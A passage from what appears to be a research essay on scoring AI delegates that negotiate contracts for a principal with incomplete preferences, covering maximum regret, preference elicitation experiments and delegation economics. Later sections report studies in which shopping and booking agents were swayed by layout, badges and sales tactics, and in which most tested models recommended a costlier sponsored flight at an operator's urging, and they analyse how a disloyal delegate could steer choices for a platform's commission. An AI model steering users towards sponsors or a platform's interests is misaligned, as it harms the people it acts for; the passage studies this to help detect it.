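Regret can serve that purpose if the list contains every possible mix of outcomes. Describe a person's weights by an arrow $u$ of length 1, and let the options be all arrows of length 1 with no negative components. The best option for this person is $u$ itself, with utility 1. An estimate $\hat u$, treated as an option, has utility $\langle \hat u, u \rangle$, the sum of the products of the two arrows' components. If $U$ is the set of arrows that fit the answers so far, the maximum regret of $\hat u$ is

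$$\max_{u \in U} \big[\,1 - \langle \hat u, u \rangle\,\big] = \tfrac12 \max_{u \in U} \lVert \hat u - u \rVert^2.$$

On this complete list, a small maximum regret means the estimate is close to the truth. But because regret scales with the square of the error, the evaluator has to bring regret down to 0.00125 to know the direction of the weights to within 0.05.

An evaluator scoring one negotiation should ask about the deals in it and stop once the winner is clear. If the delegate will work for the same principal many times, asking more questions about the weights is worthwhile because the answers stay useful when the deals change.

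### Forty questions with real people

The transplant researchers also tested their method on people. Participants compared pairs of outcomes on six objectives, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance a heart travels. The researchers began with up to 30 questions, each chosen to cut through the middle of the remaining set of weights, and stopped this stage early if the weights became precise enough. They then finished with a slower method that has a provable limit on the number of questions.

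The 26 people who completed the process answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Those who gave up stopped after 8.3 on average, and the researchers left them out of the results, so the published weights describe unusually patient people. A delegate's developer can't leave out impatient customers, so the first eight questions matter most.

Each participant then answered ten more random questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% excluding questions where the participant said the options were too close to call. The second figure rises to 93.6% if the evaluator accepts errors where the fitted utilities differ by at most 0.1. Most of these errors therefore involved options with nearly equal fitted utilities, where a wrong prediction does the person little harm.

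The researchers also gave three language models the participants' answers and written explanations and asked them to predict the same further choices. On the 130 answers from the thirteen participants who had written explanations, the fitted weights were right 82.3% of the time and the best language model set-up 79.2%. That difference of four answers is too small to show that the weights predict better, but the explanations evidently did not give the models a large advantage.

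### Wrong answers

The methods that need the fewest questions rely most heavily on each answer. If the illustrator misspeaks and says "B" when she prefers A, the evaluator will record B as a proven best deal, although it could be up to 40 points worse for her. Nothing in her other statements would reveal the mistake. Asking "A or C?" could serve as a check. B beats A under any preferences for which C does, so an answer of "C" would support an earlier "B" and contradict an earlier "A".

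Asking the same question again is a weaker check. Jamieson and Nowak distinguish random errors, which a majority vote over independent repeated answers can correct, from persistent errors, where the person gives the same wrong answer each time. They consider persistent errors natural for a single human and handle them by using comparisons with other objects. If $k$ lies between $i$ and $j$ in the ranking, comparing $i$ with $k$ and $k$ with $j$ gives indirect evidence about the order of $i$ and $j$, and the algorithm takes a vote over several such objects.

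One test used people's judgments of how similar 100 sounds were. With a two-dimensional model, the algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons and got 31% of all pairs wrong. A two-dimensional map of the sounds based on all the data still got 23% wrong, so most of the error came from the judgments or the two-dimensional model rather than from using fewer comparisons.

In the transplant study's simulations, a method optimised for perfect answers, with a nearly optimal number of questions, lost the most accuracy when answers were noisy. The study's own method needed about as many questions and had 30% less error. It allows each answer to be slightly wrong, as the 5-point tolerance discussed earlier does.

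*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, November 2026) builds noise into both the choice of questions and the decision to stop. Its simulated users judge how many times better one option is than another, with random errors. The program starts with as many comparisons as there are options. It then re-ranks the options after every answer and asks for a comparison between the top option and the highest-ranked one it has not yet been compared with.

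In a test with 15 options and moderate noise, there were 105 possible questions for the user to answer. After 30 answers, the program picked the best option in 68.2% of 1,000 trials, compared with 61.4% when it chose the additional questions at random. After 45 answers it reached 75.2%, almost the same as the 76.1% it reached with all 105. The last 60 answers mostly helped to rank options that would not have come first. A modified version of an older rule, which asks about the pair with the most influence on the estimates, did about as well.

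### When to stop asking

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's program stops asking questions when it estimates at most a 10% chance that the leading option is more than 5% worse than the best one. It also stops if it reaches a limit of two additional questions per option. With 11 or 15 options, these rules saved between 11% and 36% of the additional questions, depending on the noise. The program met the 10% threshold in only 28% to 70% of trials and reached the question limit in the others.

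Among the trials that met the standard, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of cases, just within the promised 10%. When the program assumed more consistent users, it stopped earlier, and with very noisy answers the loss exceeded 5% in more than 17% of cases. A developer who wants short interviews has a reason to assume consistent users, so an evaluator should check that assumption. All these users were simulated, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek name a trial with real people as the main next step.

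Wang and Boutilier suggest weighing the predicted improvement from a question against the burden of asking it. With a uniform prior over the illustrator's triangle, signing B without asking loses her 5.5 points on average. Asking "A or B?" removes this loss, so it is worth asking if the interruption bothers her less than losing 5.5 points would. Asking "A or C?" recovers 5.1 of those points on average. If she answers "A", the delegate would sign A, which is usually right, although her answer doesn't prove that A beats B. A delegate that only has to choose a good contract can therefore use questions that wouldn't satisfy an evaluator who needs proof.

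### Asking during the negotiation

Before the bargaining starts, the delegate doesn't know which deals it can get, and many comparisons of whole contracts would turn out to be irrelevant. Suppose the publisher refuses A, leaving B and C. If the delegate has already asked "A or B?" and heard "B", it knows that B beats C. If it heard "A", it still can't tell whether B or C is better and has to interrupt the principal again. If it had waited for the refusal, it would only have needed to ask "B or C?"

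Waiting is also risky, because an offer may expire before she replies, or the publisher may infer from a long pause that its offer is tempting. A delegate with no information about her weights also can't identify which concessions to push for, and may never get an offer like B. It seems best to start with a few questions about the issues, such as how she ranks them, and to save comparisons of whole contracts for when two real offers are open and her earlier answers don't decide between them, though even then she may have no answer.

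The evaluator should record when the delegate asked each question and which offers were open at the time. If the illustrator says she prefers B only after the delegate has signed A, her answer shows that B was the better contract, but not that the delegate could have known this when it signed. Whether it should have asked first depends on how much the question would have burdened her and whether B would still have been available when she replied.

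## Preferences not yet asked about and preferences with no answer

Suppose the publisher is offering both A and B, the delegate asks the illustrator which she would rather sign, and she says she doesn't know. She may have an unelicited preference, one she has not yet worked out or put into words. Or there may be nothing to work out, because she cares about both money and her rights and has never settled how much of one she would trade for the other. Her preference between A and B is then indeterminate. The admissible set is the same in both cases, but several of the scores calculated from it mean different things in each.

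### The admissible set and the principal's own set

Call the admissible set $U$. Let $V$ be the set of utility functions that represents the illustrator's actual preferences, so that she prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when $x$ is at least as good under every function in $V$ and better under at least one. (The representation theorems say when such a set exists.) If she spoke truthfully, the evaluator translated her correctly and the additive form fits, then every function in $V$ agrees with her statements. So $V$ lies inside $U$:

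$$V \subseteq U.$$

If $V$ contains a single function, she has a preference or a tie for every pair of contracts, and $U$ is larger only because the evaluator doesn't know which function is hers. If $V = U$, she has no preferences or ties left to report, and every remaining gap is indeterminate.

Most principals are probably somewhere in between. For example, $V$ might contain the weightings on the line from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). B beats A by 13 points at one end and 2.5 at the other. The illustrator therefore prefers B, although she has never said so, but there is no exact answer to how strongly she prefers it.

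A dominance verdict holds whatever $V$ is. If $u(x) < u(y)$ for every $u$ in $U$, the same inequality holds for every $u$ in $V$, because $V$ is a subset of $U$. D is at least 2 points worse than C at every admissible weighting, so the illustrator prefers C to D whether $V$ is one function, the whole of $U$ or anything in between. The evaluator can therefore call D a proven fault without finding out what $V$ is. A proven best deal remains best for the same reason.

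The contract mentioned earlier that scores 67, 57 and 62 is worse than C at most weightings but ties with it wherever the schedule and the rights count equally. C dominates it over $U$. But if $V$ contained only weightings where the two tie, the illustrator would be indifferent between them. The evaluator could then say only that C is never worse for her, not that she prefers it.

### Losses that depend on there being an answer

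If $V$ is a single function, the illustrator's loss from signing A is a definite amount, possibly zero, and A's maximum regret of 30 means it is at most 30 points. If $V = U$, there is no definite amount. Signing A loses her 30 points under one way of settling a question she hasn't settled, but another way puts A ahead of B by 40.

What remains in that case is the loss on which all the functions in $V$ agree. Call it the undisputed loss:

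$$L_V(x) = \max_{y \in F} \; \min_{u \in V} \; \big[u(y) - u(x)\big].$$

This is the largest lead that any one rival has over $x$ under every function in $V$. It is never negative, since $x$ is itself on the list. When $V$ has one member, it is simply the actual loss. Taking functions out of a set can only raise the minimum, so $L_U(x) \le L_V(x)$, and no lead under a function in $V$ can exceed the maximum regret over $U$. The undisputed loss therefore lies between two numbers that the evaluator can calculate without knowing $V$:

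$$L_U(x) \;\le\; L_V(x) \;\le\; MR(x).$$

| Contract | Undisputed loss if $V = U$ | Possible loss if she has one definite weighting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 to 30 |
| B | 0 | 0 to 40 |
| C | 0 | 3 to 23 |
| D | 2 | 5.4 to 26 |
| E | 19 | 24.5 to 50 |

If the illustrator has a definite weighting, either A or B was better for her than C. If $V = U$, she prefers neither A nor B to C, so she can't name a contract she would rather have had. The argument for choosing C out of caution is also weaker in that case. C was attractive because it protected against guessing her weights wrongly, and it is hard to see what it protects against if there are no weights to guess.

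Averages have the same problem. A is best in 42% of the triangle, which can be read as the probability that A is best for her only if one weighting in the triangle is hers. Otherwise, 42% is at most a forecast of how she would decide if someone made her. The question "A or B?" was worth 5.5 points to her only because she had an answer.

### Arguments that some gaps are real

The best-known argument that people can lack a preference comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and later writers, notably Ruth Chang, developed it as the small-improvement argument. For the illustrator it runs as follows:

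1. She prefers neither A nor B.
2. The publisher adds one point to A's fee score, and she prefers this sweetened version to the original A.
3. She still doesn't prefer the sweetened A to B.
4. If she had been indifferent between A and B, anything better than A would also have been better than B.

So she was not indifferent, and since she preferred neither contract, she had no preference to report. Indifference means that A and B tie under every function in $V$, and one more fee point would break all those ties.

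Sweetening also gives a rough idea of how large $V$ is. If $V$ were the whole of the illustrator's triangle, the publisher could raise B's fee score from 50 to 89 and she would still have no preference between A and B, even though B would then pay almost as well as A and be far better on the schedule and the rights. Few people would still lack a preference at that point, so $V$ is probably a good deal smaller than $U$, even if some of the gaps in her preferences are real.

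One reply is that she may have a preference but be unsure what it is. If she suspects that A is either 8 points better for her or 13 points worse, one extra point on the fee won't settle her choice, so she would behave exactly as the argument describes. The first premise is that she prefers neither contract, but all anyone has observed is that she can't say which she prefers. The philosopher Donald Regan held a similar view about value in the 1990s, that some comparisons are hard to judge but there is always a right answer.

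This reply seems stronger for value than for preference. We can at least understand the claim that one of two careers is better though nobody can tell which. It is harder to understand a preference that the illustrator can't find by thinking and that never shows up in her choices, and anyone who believes in one should explain what it consists of. It might consist of what she would reliably choose if she were informed and unhurried, which an evaluator can partly test. Cailloux and Destercke use a definition of this sort, under which someone prefers an option only if the attraction lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context. Many preferences are missing by that standard, since people choose differently, and in a predictable direction, when the same two health programmes are described to them once in lives saved and once in deaths.

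Philosophers who accept that there are gaps disagree about what a gap is. Chang thinks that A and B can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. The argument starts with a contract so much worse than A that B is plainly better than it, say one with scores of 50, 30 and 30. Raising its fee score a point at a time eventually turns it into A. Chang holds that one small step on a single issue can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, so A and B must be comparable even though none of the three ordinary relations holds between them. Critics answer that the same reasoning would prove that adding grains one at a time never makes a heap.

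John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), thinks the heap is the right model. On his view, as the fee rises, "better than B" is at first clearly false, then neither clearly false nor clearly true, and finally clearly true. He argues that a zone where definitely neither contract is better could not have vague boundaries because, by what he calls the collapsing principle, A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A and not false that A is better than B. Erik Carlson and others reject this principle. For Levi, whose rule forbids signing C, the gap is an unresolved conflict between the person's values, which further inquiry may or may not resolve.

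All of these philosophers would let the delegate sign either A or B if the illustrator's gap is real, but they disagree about C. On one common treatment of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true however one makes the vague word precise. "Some contract on the list is better than C" is then true, although neither "A is better than C" nor "B is better than C" is, so signing C looks like a fault, as it does for Levi. If C is on a par with both A and B, nothing on the list is better than C, so signing it is not a fault.

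### Experiments on missing preferences

A forced choice between two options doesn't show whether a person has a preference, because she will pick one either way. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, therefore let people postpone their choices. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains that each choice was between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes, and that the experimenters recruited everyone for two sessions so that a decision could wait for the second. People who decided at once received a small extra gain. Someone who is merely indifferent should take the extra gain, so giving it up indicates something other than indifference. Danan and Ziegelmeyer found that preferences were significantly incomplete, and that the amount of incompleteness was stable across lotteries of different riskiness.

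Paying to defer a choice doesn't show that a person has no preference, because someone who has one and hopes to know it better next week would also pay to wait. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, point out that this design requires assuming a link between incomplete preferences and a taste for keeping options open. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, let people pay 50 pence or a pound to put off choosing between headsets, and accept that deferral alone can't identify incompleteness. In their first experiment, people who deferred could try the headsets before the final choice, so some of them may only have been buying information. In the second, nobody learned anything new. In both, people who could defer were generally more consistent in the choices they did make than people who had to choose every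 time. Costa-Gomes and colleagues borrow Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values.

Cettolin and Riedl used a different signal, repeated indifference. Their participants made 21 choices between two urns, either of which could pay 15 euros. The first urn held a known mix of red and black balls, which shifted by five balls from one choice to the next. The second held an unknown mix that never changed. Participants could also take a third option, which was to declare indifference and let a random device choose. Anyone who attaches a single value to the unknown urn can be indifferent at most once across the 21 choices. Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48% took the third option at least twice. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a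 sure 7.50 euros, 90% of a new group took the third option at most once, so careless clicking is an unlikely explanation for the repeated indifference.

Some people like to randomise, though. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added a task to separate this taste from incomplete preferences. Among the half of participants who showed the odd pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences would predict, about a third behaved as a taste for randomising would predict, and the rest fitted both. So roughly a quarter of all participants were clear cases of incomplete preferences, and their difficulty was with unknown odds, whereas the illustrator knows exactly what each contract contains.

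*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) comes closer to that situation. In the study, 639 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could answer that the first gamble ranks higher, that the second does, that the two rank exactly the same, or "I don't know". For these questions, a program learned from each person's answers and predicted what she would choose in a question she never faced, and her payment depended on that prediction. The program ignored every "I don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer when a definite one would have made its prediction worse.

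Of the 639, 39% answered "I don't know" at least once, but the answer came up in only 2 to 3% of comparisons. People seem to have distinguished it from indifference. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. People answered "I don't know" about gambles that differed more than the ones they ranked equally, which fits contracts as different as A and B. The share was similar, at 37%, when people were told the odds, so Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that unsettled tastes matter more than unsettled beliefs.

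It is less clear that these people had no preference. When asked why they had answered "I don't know", 75% ticked that they did not know which gamble they preferred, which sounds more like not knowing a preference than not having one. People may also give this answer because they lack information about the options. In another treatment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the prizes or wrote them as awkward formulas, and the share who ever said "I don't know" rose to 76%. The measured rate of indecision also depends on the method. By Nielsen and Rigotti's account, 10% of people were undecided in one early design, 35% deferred in the headset study, and 87% marked at least one choice as "not sure" in another experiment.

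Nielsen and Rigotti also had everyone make the same comparisons without the last two answers. When people had a strict preference with all four answers available, they chose the other gamble 14% of the time when they had only two. Reversals were more common on questions where more people had said they didn't know, with correlations of about 0.8. If every reversal counted as a hidden gap, 98% of people would have incomplete preferences.

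Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-way question twice within one survey, separated by other questions. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Jenke and King attribute much of this switching to randomness in human responses and reject the view that these people have no opinions. They also reject the view that the questions were badly written, because better wording barely reduced the switching. If they are right, a changed answer is only weak evidence of a missing preference.

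The opposite error is to treat every "either is fine" as a preference not yet discovered, when the principal may in fact be indifferent. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many gift-card pairs as they liked from each of 50 menus, with a random pair as the reward for anyone who had chosen the whole menu. The choices of 100 of them came close to maximising a utility function, and 83% of those 100 were indifferent between at least two different pairs.

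### Preferences that form during the conversation

Some gaps in a principal's preferences close because she learns something. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that an agent is wrong to assume that a user could state her preferences if asked. They sort product features by what a user needs before she can form a view. For some features, she needs only a question. For others, she needs to see examples before she knows what she likes, and for others she needs a technical explanation.

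In one test, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Nobody could answer all ten outright. When people asked for examples, they then stated a preference in 85% of cases, and when they asked for an explanation, they did so in 75%. Similarly, an illustrator who has never heard of reversion clauses, which return the rights if a book goes out of print, can't say what one is worth to her, but she may be able to after a minute's explanation.

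Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference and didn't check whether people would have given the same one the next day. Their benchmark also covers a milder case than their argument does. Each simulated user has a target item from the start, and that item's features fix everything the user could come to want, so $V$ has one member throughout and the user only becomes aware of it. Even so, none of the five models they tested got more than 56% of users to the right item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 94.3% of cases when given the full preferences at the outset, but only 27.6% of users ended up with it after five turns of conversation.

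With a real principal, $V$ itself may shrink during the conversation, and what remains may depend on what she hears. If the delegate tells the illustrator about an artist whose drawings went on to sell as posters, she may come to care a great deal about her rights. If it tells her about one who couldn't pay the rent, she may decide to prioritize the fee. Either preference would be sincere, but she wouldn't have held it before the conversation. So the evaluator should record when she states each preference and what the delegate told her beforehand. A delegate that signed A on Monday didn't act against her preferences if she only came to prefer B on Wednesday, though one could still ask why it didn't explain the choice to her first.

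### Permitted steps that add up to a loss

Incomplete preferences cause another problem when a delegate makes several decisions in a row. Suppose the publisher drafts contract C, then offers A in its place. The delegate accepts, which is permitted because neither contract dominates the other. Later the publisher proposes replacing A with D. Again neither dominates the other, and the delegate accepts. The delegate has now traded C for D, even though C is better for the illustrator under every admissible weighting.

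If she has a definite weighting, at least one of the two swaps was a mistake. If both had been right, D would be at least as good for her as C, but it is always worse. The evaluator can prove that there was a mistake but can't tell which swap was wrong. If $V = U$, neither swap alone went against her preferences, but together they replaced C with D, which she likes less.

An evaluator checking the signed deal can catch this only if the list of feasible deals includes every deal that was open at any point in the negotiation. Looking only at the final choice, D or A, the evaluator would find nothing wrong. When the steps belong to different contracts, even a complete list for each negotiation isn't enough, and the evaluator has to check the whole record, as with the delegate that signed C twice.

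Not everyone thinks that a delegate's choices must be consistent. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that someone who doesn't know the state of the world only has to choose reasonably from the options actually available, and that any rule that respects dominance counts as rational. If C was permanently unavailable by the time the publisher proposed D, signing D was a reasonable choice between D and A. That seems a fair defence of a delegate that had no reason to expect the second proposal. The defence is weaker if the delegate could foresee the proposal, because "keep C" and "swap twice" were then both plans available at the start, and the first dominates the second.

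A delegate can avoid such losses by never accepting a deal dominated by one it has already given up. Alternatively, after swapping C for A, it can act as if the illustrator's weights were among those that favour A over C. Those weights make up 56% of her triangle, and A beats D at all of them, so the delegate would turn D down. But this is a working assumption that she never endorsed. If the delegate logged it as a preference statement, the evaluator would score the delegate against its own earlier choice.

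### Building the evaluation set

An evaluator who finds a gap like the one between A and B can learn a lot about it before scoring anything. The best time to do this is before the illustrator finds out which contract the delegate signed, because people tend to like something more once they have it.

1. **Ask again.** Leave some time, put other questions in between, and change the wording and the order of the contracts. One change of answer proves little. If everyone in Jenke and King's surveys had the same chance of giving her usual answer each time, a 23% rate of switching would put that chance at about 87%. Such a person would still vary her answer at least once in three askings about 35% of the time, compared with 75% for someone tossing a coin. If the illustrator keeps giving the same answer, the preference was unelicited, and her answer joins the other preference statements.
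2. **Sweeten one option.** Raise B's fee score until she would take B, then put it back and raise A's schedule score until she would take A. If a point or two is enough in each direction, she is close to indifferent.
3. **Offer to wait.** Give her the choice between deciding now for a small reward and deciding next week without it, and offer examples or an explanation in the meantime. If she waits and comes back with an answer that survives another asking, the gap was unelicited or at least tentative. If she comes back undecided, or sees no point in waiting, it is more likely to be indeterminate.
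4. **Label the gap** as unelicited, indeterminate or unclear, and keep the answers that led to the label.
5. **Report the verdict under both labels** wherever the gap remains open.

Sweetening is useful even when she stays undecided about the original pair. Suppose she would take B once its fee score reached 62, and A once its schedule score reached 75. These are two new preference statements:

$$28\,w_{\text{fee}} \le 70\,w_{\text{schedule}} + 60\,w_{\text{rights}}, \qquad 40\,w_{\text{fee}} \ge 25\,w_{\text{schedule}} + 60\,w_{\text{rights}}.$$

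They rule out the fee-only corner and the corner where all three issues count equally, and they reduce B's maximum regret from 40 to 8.6 and A's from 30 to 20. B now has the lowest maximum regret of the five contracts, where C had it before. If she still can't choose between the real A and the real B, the evaluator's report on four possible deals would look like this:

| Contract signed | If her preference is unelicited | If it is indeterminate |
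|---|---|---|
| A | Cost her between 0 and 20 points | No fault |
| B | Cost her between 0 and 8.6 points | No fault |
| C | Cost her between 3 and 13.3 points, because A or B was better | No single contract was better; a fault only under a rule like Levi's |
| D | Proven fault, costing between 5.4 and 18 points | Proven fault; C was better by at least 2.3 points |

The right-hand column assumes that $V$ is everything her answers leave open, so it is the most lenient reading of the delegate's choice. The evaluator should therefore assign the labels, rather than the delegate's developer. If she had no preference, neither signing A nor signing B would count as a mistake, so it is convenient for the developer to believe that she had none.

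## The room that an undominated set leaves a disloyal delegate

Suppose the platform that runs the illustrator's delegate earns a commission whenever it signs contract A for her. Her ranking of the issues leaves A, B and C undominated, so a delegate that serves the platform can sign A every time without failing a dominance check. If she weights the three issues equally, A is worth 50 to her and B is worth 80, so she loses 30 points. If anyone complains, the platform can truthfully reply that A is the best contract for someone who cares mostly about money.

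Disloyalty accounts for only part of that loss. A loyal delegate that didn't know her weights might have signed C to be safe. C is worth 62 to her, so she could have lost 18 points through the delegate's ignorance alone. Some illustrators lose nothing, because A is the contract they would have wanted anyway. If illustrators' weightings cover the triangle evenly, this is true of 42% of them, and the rest lose about 12 points on average.

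### Measuring slack

Slack is a delegate's freedom to choose among deals that the score does not penalize, together with how much the principal could lose from that choice. An evaluator can measure the freedom by counting the undominated deals, and the possible loss by taking the highest maximum regret among them.

| What she has said | Undominated contracts | Highest maximum regret among them |
|---|---|---|
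| Nothing | A, B, C, D | 70 (A) |
| The ranking of the issues | A, B, C | 40 (B) |
| The ranking, and which of A and B she prefers | The one she names | 0 |

Slack is the loss that a careless or disloyal delegate could cause without failing the check. It differs from minimax regret, which is the loss that even a careful delegate could not rule out.

No outside interest could make her lose more than the 40 points in the second row. A commission on A could make her lose at most 30, and one on C at most 23. To earn a commission on D, the delegate would have to commit a proven fault by signing D, unless it avoided asking for C and the evaluator listed only the contracts that came up.

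### Do AI agents use it?

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They told the shopping agent that its user had not specified any particular requirements, which left it wide discretion. The layout partly determined what it bought. All three models in the main experiment favoured the top row, but they differed on columns. GPT-4.1 preferred the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. The models were also less likely to choose products with a "Sponsored" tag and more likely to choose those with an "Overall Pick" badge.

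An agent that favors the top row has no stake in what appears there. But a platform that controls the layout and the badges can use such habits to sell whatever earns it the most.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in nine simulated marketplaces, with and without common sales tactics such as sponsored placement, late fees and scarcity warnings. The tactics favoured a random set of products that never included the best one for the user. Five families of models bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without the tactics and in 17.3% with them. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol improved from 51.7% to 90.0% on the general-retail tasks. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, it never bought the best one in 50 attempts at high effort.

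A dominance check would have caught those purchases, because in every task one product met all the requirements and was best on every stated preference. One follow-up experiment left the delegate room to choose. Users asked for two things, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, without saying which mattered more. Among the products it had looked at, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the one that was best on the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs. When the researchers reversed the order, it followed the new order in 41 of 50. It explained that the user wanted to prioritise whichever came first. If word order can settle a trade-off that the user left open, a seller's cues probably can too.

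An operator can also ask a delegate to favour someone. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the operator's instructions encouraged a flight-booking assistant to prefer sponsored airlines but did not require it to. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much as an equivalent one. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. The cheaper flight dominated the sponsored one, so these models did more than use the slack among undominated options. A model that will recommend a dominated flight for a sponsor will presumably also choose A over B for one, and the evidence against the model would then be much weaker. People outside the company can have a similar influence. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response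 to invented endorsements and false urgency.

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, August 2026), points out that nothing requires the companies behind agents to disclose such conflicts of interest. It proposes a legal duty of loyalty for these companies, starting with high-stakes areas such as finance and healthcare. A company would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence its agent, and could not materially harm users by steering them towards its partners. It would need users' consent before using their data for anything other than carrying out their instructions, and before certain high-stakes actions.

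They doubt that users could enforce this duty through lawsuits, because users cannot see the steering and each usually loses little. The illustrators who each lose 12 points are in this position. None of them could show from her own contract that anything went wrong, but an evaluator with access to many contracts might.

### Why a regret limit is no simple cure

The evaluator could fail any deal whose maximum regret exceeds some limit, but any limit that admits B also admits A, the contract the evaluator wanted to stop. A limit of 25 admits only C, a limit of 30 also admits A, and B needs a limit of 40.

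A strict limit also penalises a loyal delegate for being well informed. Suppose the delegate has learned from the illustrator's emails that she weights the three issues equally. It signs B, the best contract for her, and fails. To pass, it would have to sign C, which is 18 points worse for her. B's maximum regret of 40 comes entirely from weightings that the delegate, unlike the evaluator, has good reason to rule out.

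The table shows what illustrators lose if the evaluator permits only certain contracts, with a loyal delegate and with a disloyal one. Both delegates know each illustrator's weights. The disloyal delegate earns a commission on A and signs A whenever it is allowed to. When A is not permitted, it has no reason to choose anything but the best permitted contract for the illustrator. The averages assume a uniform prior over the triangle.

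| Permitted contracts | Loyal delegate: average loss | Largest loss | Delegate paid for A: average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 30 |
| B and C | 3.9 | 23 | 3.9 | 23 |
| C only | 9.5 | 23 | 9.5 | 23 |

Illustrators lose more on average when only C is permitted than they do with the delegate that takes commissions, although their largest loss is smaller. Banning only A works better, but the evaluator has to know that A is the contract with the commission. If the commission is on B, a delegate restricted to B and C will always sign B, with an average loss of 5.5 and a largest loss of 40. This is a practical argument for the disclosure rule in the Stanford brief.

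### The economics of delegation

Economists have studied this trade-off since Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* in the early 1980s. A principal has to rely on an agent that knows more than she does but wants something different. She can't pay it to act in her interest, so she gives it a list of permitted decisions and lets it choose among them. A longer list lets the agent use more of what it knows but also gives it more room to act on its bias. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, work out the best list and show that it is an interval when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. The principal then only has to set limits, such as a maximum budget, and let the agent choose anything within them.

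The best list normally depends on how likely the principal thinks each situation is. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) use minimax regret to choose a list when she has no idea how likely each one is. In their model, the decision is a number. The principal's ideal is $\theta$, which is between 0 and 1 and known only to the agent. The agent's ideal is always higher by a fixed amount $b$. For the illustrator, the number could be how far to trade other terms for a higher fee, and the agent could be a platform that takes a percentage of the fee and always wants to go further than she does. If the agent chooses $a$, the principal's regret is $(a-\theta)^2$.

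He and colleagues prove that with any fixed list, the worst-case regret is at least

$$\min\{b^2,\ \tfrac14\}.$$

If the list leaves the agent enough freedom to respond to what it knows, there is some situation in which it gets exactly what it wants, and the decision is off by the full bias $b$ from the principal's point of view. If the list doesn't, the best she can do is fix the decision at 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 at either extreme. So in this model, no fixed list has a better worst case than complete freedom when $b$ is at most 1/2, or than no freedom when $b$ is larger.

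Randomising the list can lower the worst-case regret below that of any fixed list. When $b = 1/2$, every fixed list has a worst-case regret of at least 0.25. Suppose the principal fixes the decision at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The fixed decision does badly when $\theta$ is high and the agent's choice does badly when $\theta$ is low, so mixing them lowers the worst-case regret to 3/16, or about 0.19.

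The best possible rule always allows a default decision,

$$a_0 = b\left(1 - \tfrac12 e^{\,1-1/b}\right),$$

and never allows anything between $a_0$ and $2b - a_0$. Above that gap, it sometimes allows a range of decisions whose ends are random. The gap discourages the agent from inching upwards when the default would be good enough. The worst-case regret is $a_0^2$, or 0.167 for $b = 1/2$, and He and colleagues show that no other way of using the agent's information can improve on it. The gain is much smaller when the bias is mild. For $b = 0.2$, it reduces worst-case regret from 0.04 to 0.039, so a principal with a mildly biased agent might as well give it full freedom.

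Their November paper merges two independent papers. One of them, *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, September 2026), allows the bias to vary with the situation. Its best rule has up to three parts. Where the disagreement is small enough, the agent gets its own ideal decision. Where it is larger, each report leads to a different lottery, and beyond a certain point all reports lead to the same one.

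McGovern and colleagues also ask whether a principal who delegates many decisions should link them. An evaluator might, for example, let a delegate sign A for no more than 42% of its illustrators. Earlier work found that such quotas and budgets can be the best rules when the principal knows how situations are distributed but not what the agent wants. McGovern and colleagues prove that linking brings no improvement in the worst case if the principal knows nothing about the joint distribution of the situations, provided that her losses add up across decisions and the decisions are similar enough. The 42% quota depends on the uniform prior, and would be wrong for a platform whose customers mostly want the fee. The result does not rule out linking several negotiations for one illustrator, because the evaluator then knows that the illustrator's weights are the same in all of them, which is important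 information about the joint distribution.

These models only loosely fit a delegate's choice among contracts. A, B and C don't lie on a single line, and a commission on one contract is not a constant bias in one direction. The principal in the models can also learn $\theta$ only through the agent. But the illustrator's weights are her own, so somebody can ask her about them or look at what she has said before, which should work better than a lottery.

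### Letting the delegate submit evidence

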